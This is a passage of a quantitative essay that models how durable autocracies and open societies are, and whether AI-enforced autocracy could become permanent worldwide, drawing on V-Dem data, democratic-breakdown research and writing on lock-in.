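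| Regime type | Countries at the end of 2025 | Share of countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 17% | 7% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 31% | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 32% | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 20% | 28% |

Of these countries, 21 are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on the wrong side. The true number of autocracies could therefore be from 84 to 105, or 47 to 59 percent of the total.

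These counts are not directly comparable with Klimm's long-run share of 28 percent, because V-Dem classifies more countries as autocracies than the Polity score does. In Klimm's data, the autocratic share in 2018 was below 34 percent. V-Dem's lowest count of autocracies, in 2004, was 82, or roughly 46 percent. Part of the apparent gap between today's autocratic share and Klimm's predicted long-run share is therefore due to a difference in measurement.

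Recent changes don't fit the two-rate model. The number of democracies fell from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87 by 2025. With lifetimes of 337 and 84 years, the model would have predicted a net gain of six or seven. Klimm's full model at least got the direction right, since it predicted a rise in autocracy until 2063.

The decline has also weakened many of the democracies that remain. Between 2009 and 2025, the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 to 31, while electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán's formula leaves out these partial moves, but Klimm estimates that a partial democracy is much more likely than a full one to become an autocracy.

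Autocracies still fall. Nord and colleagues report that 70 percent of those that begin to democratize succeed. But few are beginning, which is the main problem for the case for a lasting mix. Only three countries joined the list of democratizers in 2025, while ten joined the list of countries becoming more autocratic.

### When the rates change

The backsliding rate has changed greatly before. *Democratic Breakdown and Survival* (Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán, 2013) covers 20 Latin American countries and counts both democracies and semi-democracies as competitive regimes. Between 1945 and 1977, 9.3 percent of competitive regimes broke down each year, which implies a mean lifetime of about 11 years. Between 1978 and 2005, the rate was 0.8 percent, which implies a mean lifetime of 125 years. In 1977, 17 of the 20 countries were dictatorships, and by 1991 all but Cuba and Haiti had competitive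 regimes.

Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán attribute the change to political leaders and movements that were less radical and more committed to democracy for its own sake, and to a more democratic region. Neither economic development nor growth directly explained it. If the chance of collapse had been 5 percent a year throughout, the change in b alone would have lowered the settled autocratic share from 65 percent to 14 percent. Both results are still mixes, so a large change in the rates does not by itself refute the argument.

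A harder challenge is evidence that a country's chance of political change is not constant. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, used V-Dem data from 1900 to 2021 to measure how long countries kept roughly the same political institutions. Very long periods without change were far more common than a constant yearly chance would produce. They estimate that about one period in ten lasts more than a decade and about one in 100 more than a century. If the yearly chance were constant and one in ten lasted more than a decade, only one in 10 billion would last more than a century.

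In a pattern like this, the longest periods dominate the average so heavily that it has no finite value. The formula for the stationary mix would then no longer apply, because it needs a mean lifetime for each regime type. Uhlig and colleagues also found that countries pass through different ranges of regimes, even in the long run. Some keep much the same regime for decades, while others change repeatedly. Klimm's test for the influence of the past would probably have missed this, because it went back over at most seven yearly scores.

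This finding does not show that autocracies last forever. A country can change its institutions substantially and still be an autocracy, so the periods that Uhlig and colleagues measured are not the lifetimes of autocracies. Also, 122 years of data cannot establish that the average length of these periods is infinite. Only the democratic region of their map stayed stable throughout. A stable autocratic region appeared in the middle of the twentieth century and has weakened since.

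Even if the chance of change declines with time, every period of stability may still end. Uhlig and colleagues found that the yearly chance falls roughly in proportion to the time already elapsed, to about 2 percent after 50 years and 1 percent after 100. That decline is slow enough that no period lasts forever. But with a faster decline, such as a collapse chance that starts at 1 percent a year and halves every century, an autocracy would have about a 24 percent chance of never falling. If b were constant, every country would then eventually become a permanent autocracy, even though the collapse chance never reached zero.

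## How small the collapse chance must be, and over what period

If rates are constant and countries are independent, the long-run mix depends only on the ratio of b to c, so a tiny collapse chance does not by itself make the world autocratic. For example, if each autocracy had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in any year, and each open society had the same chance of becoming autocratic, half of all countries would be open in the long run.

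The table below shows how the share changes as autocracies become more durable. In the third column, open societies keep their mean lifetime of 337 years, and in the last column they last ten times as long on average.

| Mean lifetime of an autocracy | Collapse chance per year | Autocratic share if open societies last 337 years | Autocratic share if open societies last 3,370 years |
|---|---|---|---|
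| 84 years | 1.2% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 75% | 23% |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 96.7% | 75% |
| 100,000 years | 0.001% | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| 1 million years | 0.0001% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

If open societies last 337 years, lengthening the life of autocracies from 84 to 1,000 years adds 55 percentage points to their share. Lengthening it from 100,000 years to a million adds only 0.3 points, because few open societies remain when autocracies last 100,000 years.

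### The thresholds

For autocracies to make up a share s of all countries, they must last s/(1 − s) times as long as open societies. That is 9 times as long for a 90 percent share and 99 times as long for 99 percent.

| Settled autocratic share | Autocratic lifetime needed if open societies last 337 years | Autocratic lifetime needed if open societies last 3,370 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 337 years | 3,370 years |
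| 90% | 3,030 years | 30,300 years |
| 99% | 33,400 years | 334,000 years |
| 99.9% | 337,000 years | 3.37 million years |

If open societies last 337 years on average, autocracies need a collapse chance of about 1 in 3,000 a year to reach a 90 percent share, and about 1 in 33,000 to reach 99 percent. AI would have to make autocracies last 36 times as long as their historical average of 84 years to reach 90 percent, and about 400 times as long to reach 99 percent.

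Autocracies would not have to last as long to reach a given share of the world if AI also weakened open societies. If open societies lasted only 34 years on average, autocracies would need to last about 300 years to reach a 90 percent share, which is less than four times their historical lifetime. A 90 percent autocratic world could therefore result from a modest fall in autocracies' chance of collapse (c) and a large rise in open societies' chance of becoming autocratic (b).

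### How durable open societies are

The thresholds are proportional to the lifetime of open societies, so any error in that lifetime changes them by the same percentage. Klimm's long-run mix implies that open spells last 216 years on average, which would lower the thresholds to about 1,940 years for 90 percent and 21,400 years for 99 percent.

Some estimates for rich, long-established democracies come close to a lifetime of 3,370 years. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, used historical data to estimate how the yearly risk of breakdown varies with income, economic growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and the regimes of neighboring countries. For a country like the United States, the risk was 0.04 percent a year by the Polity measure and 0.07 percent by V-Dem's. The yearly risk of losing Freedom House's "free" rating, a stricter test, was 0.6 percent. If these risks stayed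 constant, the mean lifetimes would be about 2,500, 1,400 and 170 years.

In a shorter article for Good Authority, Treisman put the American risk at less than 1 in 3,000 for 2016, down from a 19th-century peak of almost 1 in 25. *Why Democracies Survive*, which analyses breakdowns between 1920 and 2019, likewise concludes that affluent democracies are very likely to endure if their wealth comes from industry rather than oil or minerals.

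Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. A fourth measure of democracy gave an American risk of 1 in 5 million a year, so the choice of data can change the answer by a factor of thousands. The speed of American democracy's decline since those estimates would also be surprising if the risk of breakdown were really below 1 in 1,000 a year. Nord and colleagues report that the United States ceased to be a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, and that the speed of its decline is unprecedented in modern history. They still class it as an electoral democracy, so it has not broken down in Treisman's sense.

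Democracies in general have broken down much more often than these estimates imply for the United States. Treisman counts 22 to 40 democratic breakdowns between 2000 and 2018, depending on the measure. With roughly 90 democracies at a time, that is 1.3 to 2.3 percent a year, or a mean lifetime of 43 to 78 years. Many of these breakdowns were probably short-lived, since Treisman also reports that only 15 of V-Dem's democracies became autocracies between 2000 and 2020, while 19 autocracies became democracies. Those 15 losses imply a mean lifetime of about 120 years, which would put the 90 percent threshold at about 1,080 years.

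If some open societies are durable and others fragile, the durable ones largely determine how autocratic the world can become. Suppose open societies last 3,370 years in half of all countries and 100 years in the other half, while autocracies last 10,000 years everywhere. In the long run, 87 percent of countries would be autocratic, and about 96 percent of the remaining open societies would be in the durable half. Autocracies would have to last about 14,100 years for the autocratic share to reach 90 percent.

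### Three clocks

Whether autocracy counts as permanent depends on how long the mix takes to settle, how long a given autocracy lasts, and how far ahead one is looking. The settled share does not show either of the first two.

If open societies last 337 years on average, the world approaches its stationary mix over several centuries, even if autocracies last a million years, because the settling time is shorter than the mean lifetime of open societies. If autocracies last 10,000 years instead, their share would rise from today's 51 percent to more than 90 percent after about 620 years.

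During the first century, it would barely matter whether such durable autocracies could fall. The autocratic share would reach 63.4 percent if they lasted 10,000 years and 63.9 percent if they never fell, a difference of about one country. That is far too small to show from the shares alone whether the collapse chance was zero. Over 1,000 years, the gap would widen to about three percentage points. The backsliding rate drives the early changes in the autocratic share, while the collapse chance mainly affects its eventual level.

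Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, which examines whether people can predictably improve the far future, models "nullifying events," after which the world's earlier state no longer affects its present one. The two-rate model works the same way. We can imagine that seizures of power strike every country at rate b and leave it an autocracy, whatever it was before. Openings strike at rate c and leave it an open society. After the first event of either kind, the country's original regime makes no difference to its future. The settling time is the average wait for that event.

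Tarsney points out that an intervention makes a persistent difference only if both the state it brings about and the state that would otherwise have existed are lasting. So durable autocracy alone does not give today's events a lasting effect. Suppose autocracies last 10,000 years and open societies 337, and someone prevents a coup in an open society. This would raise the country's chance of being open 1,000 years later by only about 5 percentage points, because it would probably have become an autocracy by then even without the coup.

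A particular autocracy can last far longer than the settling time. If autocracies last 10,000 years on average, 99 percent survive a century, 90 percent survive a millennium and 37 percent survive 10,000 years. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving a given period, an autocracy needs a mean lifetime about 100 times as long.

How small c must be then depends on the horizon, and writers on lock-in have chosen very different ones:

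- 80,000 Hours defines stable totalitarianism as a regime that lasts many millennia or forever.
- Finnveden and colleagues still count a lock-in of values that eventually ends, if it lasts at least millions of years and greatly affects how good the long-run future is.
- Karnofsky uses the term for arrangements that stay in place indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years."
- MacAskill, in the essay for Forethought, sets no number of years. An effect is persistent if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime.

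To have a 99 percent chance of lasting a million years, an autocracy would need a mean lifetime of about 100 million years, or a collapse chance of about 1 in 100 million a year. That chance is about 3,000 times smaller than the one needed for a world that is 99 percent autocratic. So AI could make nearly all countries autocratic without making any autocracy last as long as Finnveden and colleagues have in mind.

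The result of MacAskill's test depends on how long civilization lasts. Tarsney notes that civilization could survive on Earth for about another 500 million years, until the sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. A 10,000-year autocracy would take up 0.002 percent of that time. If civilization lasted only 20,000 more years, the same autocracy would take up half of them.

An autocracy can be very likely to last through a finite period even if its yearly collapse chance, c, is slightly above zero. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects aliens to arrive in about a billion years. If that is the horizon, an autocracy with a yearly collapse chance of 1 in 100 billion would have a 99 percent chance of lasting until then, so reducing c to zero would make almost no difference.

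### A mix in theory, total autocracy in practice

A world can therefore have a stationary mix and still be totally autocratic for practical purposes. In the example where autocracies last 10,000 years on average and about six of 179 countries are open, an autocracy somewhere in the world would become an open society about once every 58 years. Someone who lived under one of these autocracies for 80 years would have a 0.8 percent chance of seeing it become open. At the historical collapse chance, that figure would be about 61 percent.

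For almost everyone alive in any given century, such a world would be much like the one the ratchet argument predicts. If autocracies lasted 100,000 years, the two worlds would be even more alike, with 0.6 open societies on average and a new one appearing only about once every 560 years.

The mix of autocracies and open societies could also be locked in even if no single country was. MacAskill argues that a society can be locked into a narrow range of paths that involve constant change, such as cycles of boom and bust. A world that is always about 97 percent autocratic, with a changing handful of open societies, would be an example. Its long-run shares would be predictable even though the future of any one country was not.

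This is harder to call total autocracy over longer periods. Over a million years, with autocracies that last 10,000 years, each country would go through about 97 open spells, totaling roughly 33,000 years of open government. That is more than six times the length of recorded history, but only about 3 percent of the million years, and people living between the open spells would gain nothing from them. Whether the world counts as totally autocratic depends on whether the question is about the people alive at one time or the whole course of civilization.

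Even a few surviving open societies may also raise the chance that autocracies collapse. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. If Caplan is right, that is another reason to expect the collapse chance to shrink as open societies disappear.

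### Most countries, every country, and every country for good

"Autocracy takes over the world" can mean that most countries are autocracies at most times, that every country is an autocracy at some moment, or that every country becomes an autocracy permanently. A constant, positive chance of collapse affects each of these outcomes differently.

It allows most countries to be autocracies at most times, and this needs no extraordinary technology. Autocracies only have to outlast open societies.

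It also allows every country to be an autocracy at the same time, an outcome that independent countries will eventually reach by chance.

A small chance of collapse would not let every country remain an autocracy for good. Even if all 179 countries were autocracies with a mean lifetime of 10,000 years, the first would become an open society after about 56 years on average. Each autocracy would be almost certain to survive a century, but the chance that all of them did would be about 17 percent.

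A world without any open society is therefore much harder to maintain than a single autocracy. For a 99 percent chance that none of the 179 autocracies fell within a century, their mean lifetime would have to be about 1.8 million years. For the same chance over a million years, it would have to be about 18 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. If c is constant and positive, the ratchet argument's conclusion is literally false, but it can be a good approximation over a chosen period if c is small enough.

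### Countries, people and power

All these shares count countries equally, so they can differ widely from the shares of people who live under each type of regime. By V-Dem's measure, 19 countries became democracies between 2000 and 2020, and 15 became autocracies. But those 15 included India and Bangladesh, and Treisman estimates that almost 2 billion people lived in the new autocracies, compared with 370 million in the new democracies.

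The decline in liberal democracy is largest when countries are weighted by the size of their economies. Nord and colleagues find that the average score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index has fallen 10 percent from its 2012 peak when every country counts equally, and 30 percent from its 2003 peak when countries are weighted by population. When they are weighted by economic size, the average has fallen more than 36 percent from its 2000 peak, and since 2019 it has been at its lowest level in over 50 years.

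If large and small countries had the same rates, the share of the world's people living in autocracies would on average equal the share of countries that are autocracies. But a few countries contain much of the world's population, so the share of people would vary far more around that average. The formula gives an autocratic share of 96.7 percent of countries whether the last six open societies are small island states or include India and the United States.

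## What changes if total autocracy cannot be undone

The calculations so far assume that an autocracy's chance of collapse does not depend on the rest of the world. But if autocracies fall partly because open societies exist, a world that lost its last open society might never regain one. The ratchet argument would then return in a new form, because autocracies could fall only while at least one open society remained.

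### A world with no outside

Caplan argues for this kind of dependence in "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He points out that Stalin and Mao were most secure while their policies were starving millions, and that reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that the two regimes could have continued as before, but their new leaders were unwilling to.

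He thinks the main reason was probably the contrast with richer, freer countries, which senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves. A regime could isolate itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then risk falling dangerously far behind.

If there were no free countries, a totalitarian regime would not face this dilemma. A world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. Caplan thinks a handful of totalitarian states, like the three superpowers in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than those of the twentieth century, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. The main danger to them would be secession, because any new country might liberalize and make the others look bad.

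Caplan's estimates depend heavily on the number of countries. He puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5 percent, but this drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. Part of this gap is a matter of definition, since a world government would normally leave fewer independent countries. Caplan admits that the numbers involve guesswork.

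Caplan's argument applies less well to milder autocracies. Totalitarian regimes cause enormous hardship by trying to remake their people, while many authoritarian governments provide reasonable prosperity. Caplan expects contact with richer countries to be only mildly demoralizing for authoritarian governments. The collapse chance, c, covers both kinds of regime, so losing the last open society might reduce c by less than his argument suggests. The loosening he describes also did not always lead to an open society. China became less totalitarian after Mao's death but remained a dictatorship.

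### Counting autocratic blocs

Suppose the world is divided into N blocs, k of them autocratic. Each open bloc becomes autocratic at rate b, so k rises by one at rate (N − k)b. Each autocratic bloc opens at rate c, so k falls by one at rate kc. Suppose also that c is positive as long as at least one bloc is open, and zero once none are. Then if k reaches N, it stays there.

Let h_k be the average time the world takes to go from k autocratic blocs to k + 1. If an autocracy opens first, the world has to get back from k − 1 to k before it can try again. Allowing for these setbacks gives:

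h_k = (1 + kc × h_(k−1)) / ((N − k)b)

The average time from a fully open world to total autocracy is the sum of these steps, from h_0 to h_(N−1). With two blocs, the first step takes 1/(2b) on average, because either bloc could fall. The second takes 1/b + c/(2b²). The total is:

T = 3/(2b) + c/(2b²)

The first term is the average wait if autocracies never open, and the second is the delay that openings cause. For any number of blocs, the sum simplifies to:

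T = 1/(b + c) × (x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … + x^N/N), where x = 1 + c/b

If c is zero, x is 1, and the formula gives the earlier timetable for permanent autocracies. If c is positive, x is greater than 1, and the wait eventually grows exponentially with the number of blocs. The table shows the average wait if open societies last 337 years.

| Number of blocs | Autocracies last 84 years | Autocracies last 1,000 years | Autocracies last 10,000 years | Autocracies never fall |
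|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,180 years | 562 years | 511 years | 506 years |
| 5 | 57,000 years | 1,180 years | 800 years | 770 years |
| 10 | 86 million years | 2,860 years | 1,070 years | 987 years |
| 195 | 10¹³⁶ years | 10²⁵ years | 42,000 years | 1,970 years |

With five blocs and autocracies that last 10,000 years, openings delay total autocracy by only about 30 years, so the ratchet argument works almost as well as it would if autocracies never fell.

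If autocracies last 84 years on average, as they have historically, it takes an average of about 57,000 years for all five blocs to become autocratic. About 53,000 of those years come after four blocs are first autocratic at the same time. At that point, any of the four could open but only one bloc is left to fall, and the chance that the next change completes the takeover is about 1 in 17. There is still about a 1.5 percent chance of total autocracy within the first 1,000 years.

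If 195 countries changed regime independently at historical rates, total autocracy would in effect never happen, so it would make no practical difference that it was permanent. Even if 194 of them were autocracies, more than two would become open societies in an average year, while the last open society would have a 0.3 percent chance of falling that year. The average wait for total autocracy would be 10¹³⁶ years, and the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old.

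This changes if autocracies become durable enough. If they lasted 100,000 years on average, 195 independent countries would all be autocratic after about 2,230 years, not much later than if autocracies never fell.

The number of blocs therefore matters as much as the chance of collapse, and it is hard to measure. Caplan treats the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point because its regimes were so closely connected. Countries may also belong to one bloc in some respects and be independent in others. The true number of blocs is presumably between two and 195. At historical rates, the average wait for total autocracy would be about a thousand years with two blocs and effectively forever with 195.

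### If total autocracy can be undone

If autocracies can still fall when no open society is left, the world will move in and out of total autocracy. Once the mix has settled, the chance that all N blocs are autocratic at a random moment is the settled autocratic share multiplied by itself N times, or (A*)^N. For this to be an even chance, autocracies must have a mean lifetime of:

337 / (2^(1/N) − 1) years

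That is about 2,270 years with five blocs and 94,600 years with 195 countries.

With five blocs and autocracies that last 2,270 years, the world would be totally autocratic about half the time if total autocracy could be undone. If total autocracy were permanent, the world would enter it after about 920 years on average.

Total autocracy can dominate the long run even if it is not permanent. Suppose five blocs change regime at the historical rates, except that when all five are autocratic, each one's mean lifetime rises to a million years. The first bloc would then open after about 200,000 years on average, and the mean lifetime of an autocracy would return to 84 years. The world would take about another 53,000 years to become totally autocratic again, so it would spend roughly 79 percent of its time in total autocracy.

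### How much neighbors matter

Studies of how democracy spreads give some evidence about whether autocracies need open societies around them to fall. In *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (2006), Gleditsch and Ward used a two-state model like the one here, but let the yearly chances depend on circumstances such as a country's income, its history of conflict, and the regimes of other countries within 500 kilometers.

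A typical autocracy with few democratic neighbors had well below a 1.5 percent chance of becoming a democracy each year. When more than three-quarters of its neighbors were democracies, the chance was above 10 percent, and higher still if a neighbor had just democratized. If these chances stayed constant, autocracies would last more than 67 years on average in the first case and less than 10 in the second. A larger share of democracies worldwide also made autocracies more likely to democratize.

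Gleditsch and Ward suggest several reasons for this. Democracies may support opposition movements abroad, and rulers may fear democracy less after seeing that former autocrats elsewhere kept some influence. That reassurance would disappear along with the open societies, as would the envy of richer countries that Caplan emphasizes.

If autocracies become less likely to collapse as open societies disappear, the world moves toward total autocracy faster, even while some open societies remain. Suppose there are five blocs, and an autocracy's chance of collapse is proportional to the share of the other blocs that are open. If that chance is 1/84 a year when all the others are open, the average wait for total autocracy is about 8,100 years, instead of 57,000 with a fixed chance.

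The influence of neighbors may be weaker than this example assumes. *Diffusion Is No Illusion* (Brinks and Coppedge 2006) found that between 1972 and 1996, countries tended to move toward the average level of political freedom among the countries on their borders, measured on a 13-point scale based on Freedom House ratings. In years when a country's rating changed, it closed about 23 percent of the gap in a version of the model that allows for fixed differences between individual countries. The estimate is 6.5 percent in a version that allows only for differences between regions.

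Most countries did not change in most years, and Brinks and Coppedge found that pressure from neighbors was not enough to start a change unless a country was ready to move for other reasons. Leeson and Dean, in *The Democratic Domino Theory* (2009), found that neighbors had a fairly weak effect in data on more than 130 countries from 1850 to 2000. A country's level of democracy moved by only about 11 percent of the average change among its neighbors.

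In Brinks and Coppedge's model, neighbors with equally autocratic regimes put no pressure on one another to change. In a totally autocratic world, no country would therefore be under pressure to democratize, and if one did open, its neighbors would push it back toward autocracy. Contagion in Randahl's simulations also works in both directions. So even if a new open society could emerge in a totally autocratic world, it might not last as long as open societies do today.

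### When a fall only changes the ruler

Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014), in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, dispute the idea that democracy simply spreads from one country to the next. They object that many earlier studies count any democratic neighbor as evidence, however long it has been a democracy. By that standard, Mexico's transition in 2000 would support the theory because Mexico borders the United States, which had been a democracy for some two centuries. But a neighbor that has been democratic for that long cannot explain why transitions happen in clusters.

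Houle and colleagues separate the fall of an autocracy from what replaces it. Using data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004, they found that economic crises trigger the fall. A crisis leaves a ruler with less money to reward supporters and pay for repression. Democratic surroundings mainly affect what follows, making it more likely that a democracy will replace the fallen regime. In the published version of the study, *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), international political shocks also help bring autocracies down.

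The collapse chance in the two-rate model, c, is the yearly chance that an autocracy falls multiplied by the chance that an open society replaces it. For example, if 5 percent of autocracies fell each year and 24 percent of those falls led to open societies, c would be 1.2 percent. If the disappearance of open societies cut that 24 percent to 2 percent, c would be 0.1 percent. Rulers would fall as often as before, but nearly every fall would produce another autocracy, so autocracy would last 1,000 years on average in each country.

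If Houle and colleagues are right, a totally autocratic world might be full of coups and revolutions. It could stay autocratic permanently even if every regime in it eventually fell. This requires less than Caplan's scenario, in which the rulers themselves become secure.

### Could a world autocracy fall from within?

The best evidence that total autocracy can be undone is that it may have been undone before. 80,000 Hours notes that V-Dem classifies every country as autocratic before 1849, because of limits on who could vote. If so, democracy arose in a world that had no democracies. But the result depends on the definition. Gleditsch and Ward, who use the Polity scale and do not require broad voting rights, count about 5 percent of states as democracies in 1816.

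This history shows that autocracies can open without an example to follow, but it is much weaker evidence about a world of AI-enforced autocracies. Some of the countries that V-Dem counts as autocratic before 1849 already had elected legislatures and competing parties, and mainly needed to extend the vote. Their governments also depended on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could demand something in return.

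A world autocracy would also face no threat of foreign intervention. But Gleditsch and Ward find few clear cases in which foreign intervention produced a democracy, and most regimes that foreign powers impose are autocratic. Rulers would be safer without this threat, but the chance of collapse might not fall much.

Succession would remain a problem for human rulers. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse under Gorbachev if the Politburo had considered only hard-liners for the leadership. A world regime could make the same mistake, although its candidates would have had less reason to doubt the system. In some countries, the rulers have started the move to democracy. In Uruguay, for example, military representatives and politicians agreed at a private meeting in the Naval Club to restore open elections. If AI systems took over the work of such officers, fewer people would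 be in a position to make such a bargain.

A single world government could also divide. If it broke into ten independent autocracies, each with a mean lifetime of 10,000 years, the first would become an open society after about 1,000 years on average. If none of the ten could collapse, division would only replace one autocracy with ten. The ten states would also lack the uncontested dominance that Finnveden and colleagues consider necessary for stability over millions of years.

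Rivalry among the new states could instead help them last. Orwell's superpowers help keep one another in power by serving as external enemies, and Gleditsch and Ward found some support for this idea. Autocracies with long-running international rivalries were more likely to endure, while those with a long record of peace on their own territory were less likely to. A world government would have no foreign enemy to justify its rule, so in this respect it might be less stable than several hostile autocracies.

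Drift is harder to assess. Over thousands of years, a regime could gradually relax its control with no rival to punish it for doing so. It might also miss a coming disaster. Caplan points out that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But disasters do not reliably bring such regimes down. Mao remained in power after a famine that killed about 30 million people.

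These possibilities make it hard to justify a collapse chance of exactly zero, especially if the last open society disappeared before AI had replaced most of the people rulers depend on. None of them shows that the chance would stay at its historical level.

### When collapses coincide

AI could also cause autocracies to fall together. If many governments used the same AI system for surveillance and policing, a flaw in it, a successful cyberattack or the failure of a shared supplier could disable all those governments at once. For this type of failure, countries that bought the same system would in effect be a single bloc.

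Total autocracy could arrive sooner if autocracies collapse together. Suppose that all autocracies become open societies at the same moment, about once every 84 years on average, and never at any other time. Each autocracy is as likely to collapse as before. If open societies still fall independently, the average wait for total autocracy drops from 57,000 years to about 10,600 with five blocs, and from 10¹³⁶ years to about 5.6 billion with 195 countries.

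If autocracies collapse only through shared failures, nothing reverses their spread between one failure and the next. The world reaches total autocracy the first time one of these intervals is long enough for every open society to fall. With independent collapses, some autocracies are usually opening while others are forming.

Shared failures would also make total autocracy last longer, assuming it could end at all. If 195 autocracies each lasted 10,000 years on average and fell independently, the first would open after about 50 years on average. If they could only fall together, the average wait would be 10,000 years, but every country would then open at once.

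A worldwide opening might be easier to sustain than an opening in one country, because each new open society would have open neighbors. The Eastern European countries whose regimes fell in 1989 had this advantage, and they also had established democracies to the west. But after a long period of total autocracy, there would be no established democracies to copy or get help from. According to Houle and colleagues, a fallen autocracy is most likely to give way to another under those conditions.

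## Whether regimes become harder to topple with age

So far, every autocracy in the model has had the same chance of collapsing each year, regardless of age. In practice, regimes may become more secure as they age. Whether this changes the long-run mix depends on how far the risk of collapse falls, and above all on whether it ever stops falling.

A modest decline in the risk of collapse as autocracies age changes the long-run mix very little. The settled autocratic share is still the mean lifetime of autocracies divided by the sum of the two mean lifetimes, however the risk varies with age. Suppose an autocracy has a 3 percent chance of giving way to an open society in each of its first ten years, and a 1 percent chance in every later year. Its mean lifetime is about 83 years, almost the same as the historical 84. If open societies last 337 years on average, the autocratic share settles at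 about 20 percent, as it did with a constant risk. The thresholds for constant collapse chances also still apply if they are read as thresholds for mean lifetimes. The formula fails only if the mean lifetime is infinite.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a regime might grow steadily more secure. The leaders of a new world government make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity." The point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, because the leaders need only enough security to reach the next stage.

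MacAskill also gives reasons why old regimes might face fewer shocks. Inventions, natural disasters and leaders' own mistakes have often upset established governments. He expects advanced AI to forecast and manage many of these dangers, and he expects inventions to become rarer as civilization runs out of major technologies to discover.

He does not give a figure for the risk of failure at each stage, and the result depends heavily on it. The table compares three possibilities for an autocracy with a 5 percent chance of falling in its first decade. In the second column, that risk stays the same every decade. In the third, each stage carries a 5 percent risk but lasts twice as long as the one before. In the last, the stages still double in length, but the risk per stage halves each time, from 5 percent to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on.

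| Age of the autocracy | Still standing if the risk is 5% per decade | Still standing if the risk is 5% per stage | Still standing if the risk per stage also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 70 years | 70% | 86% | 91% |
| 310 years | 20% | 77% | 91% |
| 1,270 years | 0.1% | 70% | 90% |
| 10,230 years | effectively 0% | 60% | 90% |

If autocracies face a steady 5 percent risk of falling at each stage, every one eventually falls, because the chance of surviving all the stages so far shrinks toward zero. But it takes only 27 stages to pass a billion years, and a quarter of autocracies would survive that long.

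Their mean lifetime is infinite. To see why, suppose that regimes fall only at the end of a stage, which simplifies the sum without changing the conclusion. Every autocracy lives through the first 10 years. Then 95 percent of them live through the next 20, which adds 19 years to the average, and about 90 percent live through the 40 after that, which adds 36. Each stage adds 1.9 times as much as the previous one, so the total grows without limit:

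10 + 19 + 36.1 + 68.6 + …

The world then never settles into a lasting mix that includes open societies. Autocracies keep falling, but a growing share of countries are in an extremely long autocratic spell, so the autocratic share slowly approaches 100 percent. If every country started open, and open societies lasted 337 years on average, about 0.5 percent of countries would be open after 10,000 years and about 0.05 percent after 100,000.

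If the risk halves at each stage, about 90 percent of autocracies never fall at all. The chance of surviving every stage is:

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90

This is the ratchet argument with a small delay, because only about one new autocracy in ten ever falls. A world that started fully open would be 99 percent autocratic after 1,700 to 1,800 years, compared with 1,550 years if no autocracy fell.

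Ord (2023) gives the general condition for this outcome in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have lasted. If the yearly risks of something ending add up to a finite total over all future time, it has some chance of lasting forever, and that chance rises with age. In the example, that chance is 90 percent for a new autocracy and 95 percent for one that has survived its first decade.

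### How fast the risk must fall

By the same sum, a regime's mean lifetime is infinite if its risk of falling at each stage is 50 percent or less. If that risk is r, a fraction 1 − r of the regimes that reach one stage survive to the next, which is twice as long. Each stage therefore adds 2(1 − r) times as much to the mean as the one before, and the sum is finite only if this factor is below 1.

At a risk of 60 percent, the contributions are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the mean lifetime is 50 years. At 50 percent, every stage contributes 10 years, so the total grows without limit. An autocracy with only an even chance of surviving each doubling of its age would therefore have an infinite mean lifetime, provided the pattern continued forever.

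A 50 percent risk of collapse each time a regime's age doubles means a yearly risk of about one divided by its age. An 84-year-old autocracy would have a 1 in 84 chance of collapse that year, which is the historical average. The periods of institutional stability that Uhlig and colleagues measured follow roughly this pattern, although a change of institutions need not end an autocracy.

Near the threshold, however, the infinite mean has almost no practical effect. If the risk is 50 percent per stage, the first ten stages together add only 100 years to the mean. If open societies lasted 337 years, the autocratic share would be only about 23 percent after about 10,000 years, and it would take more than 10⁹⁰ years to reach 90 percent. But with a 5 percent risk per stage, most countries would be autocratic within a few centuries. An infinite mean lifetime therefore guarantees an autocratic world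 only in the limit, and the risk per stage determines how long the world takes to get close to it.

### A minimum risk

An autocracy's mean lifetime becomes finite again if its yearly risk of collapse can never fall below some fixed minimum. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, the mean cannot exceed 10,000 years, however the regime strengthens. If an autocracy faces this risk on top of the 5 percent per stage, its mean lifetime is about 6,400 years, and the mix becomes stationary again with an autocratic share of about 95 percent. If nothing else brought autocracies down, the minimum would have to be at least about 1 in 3,000 to keep their share below 90 percent.

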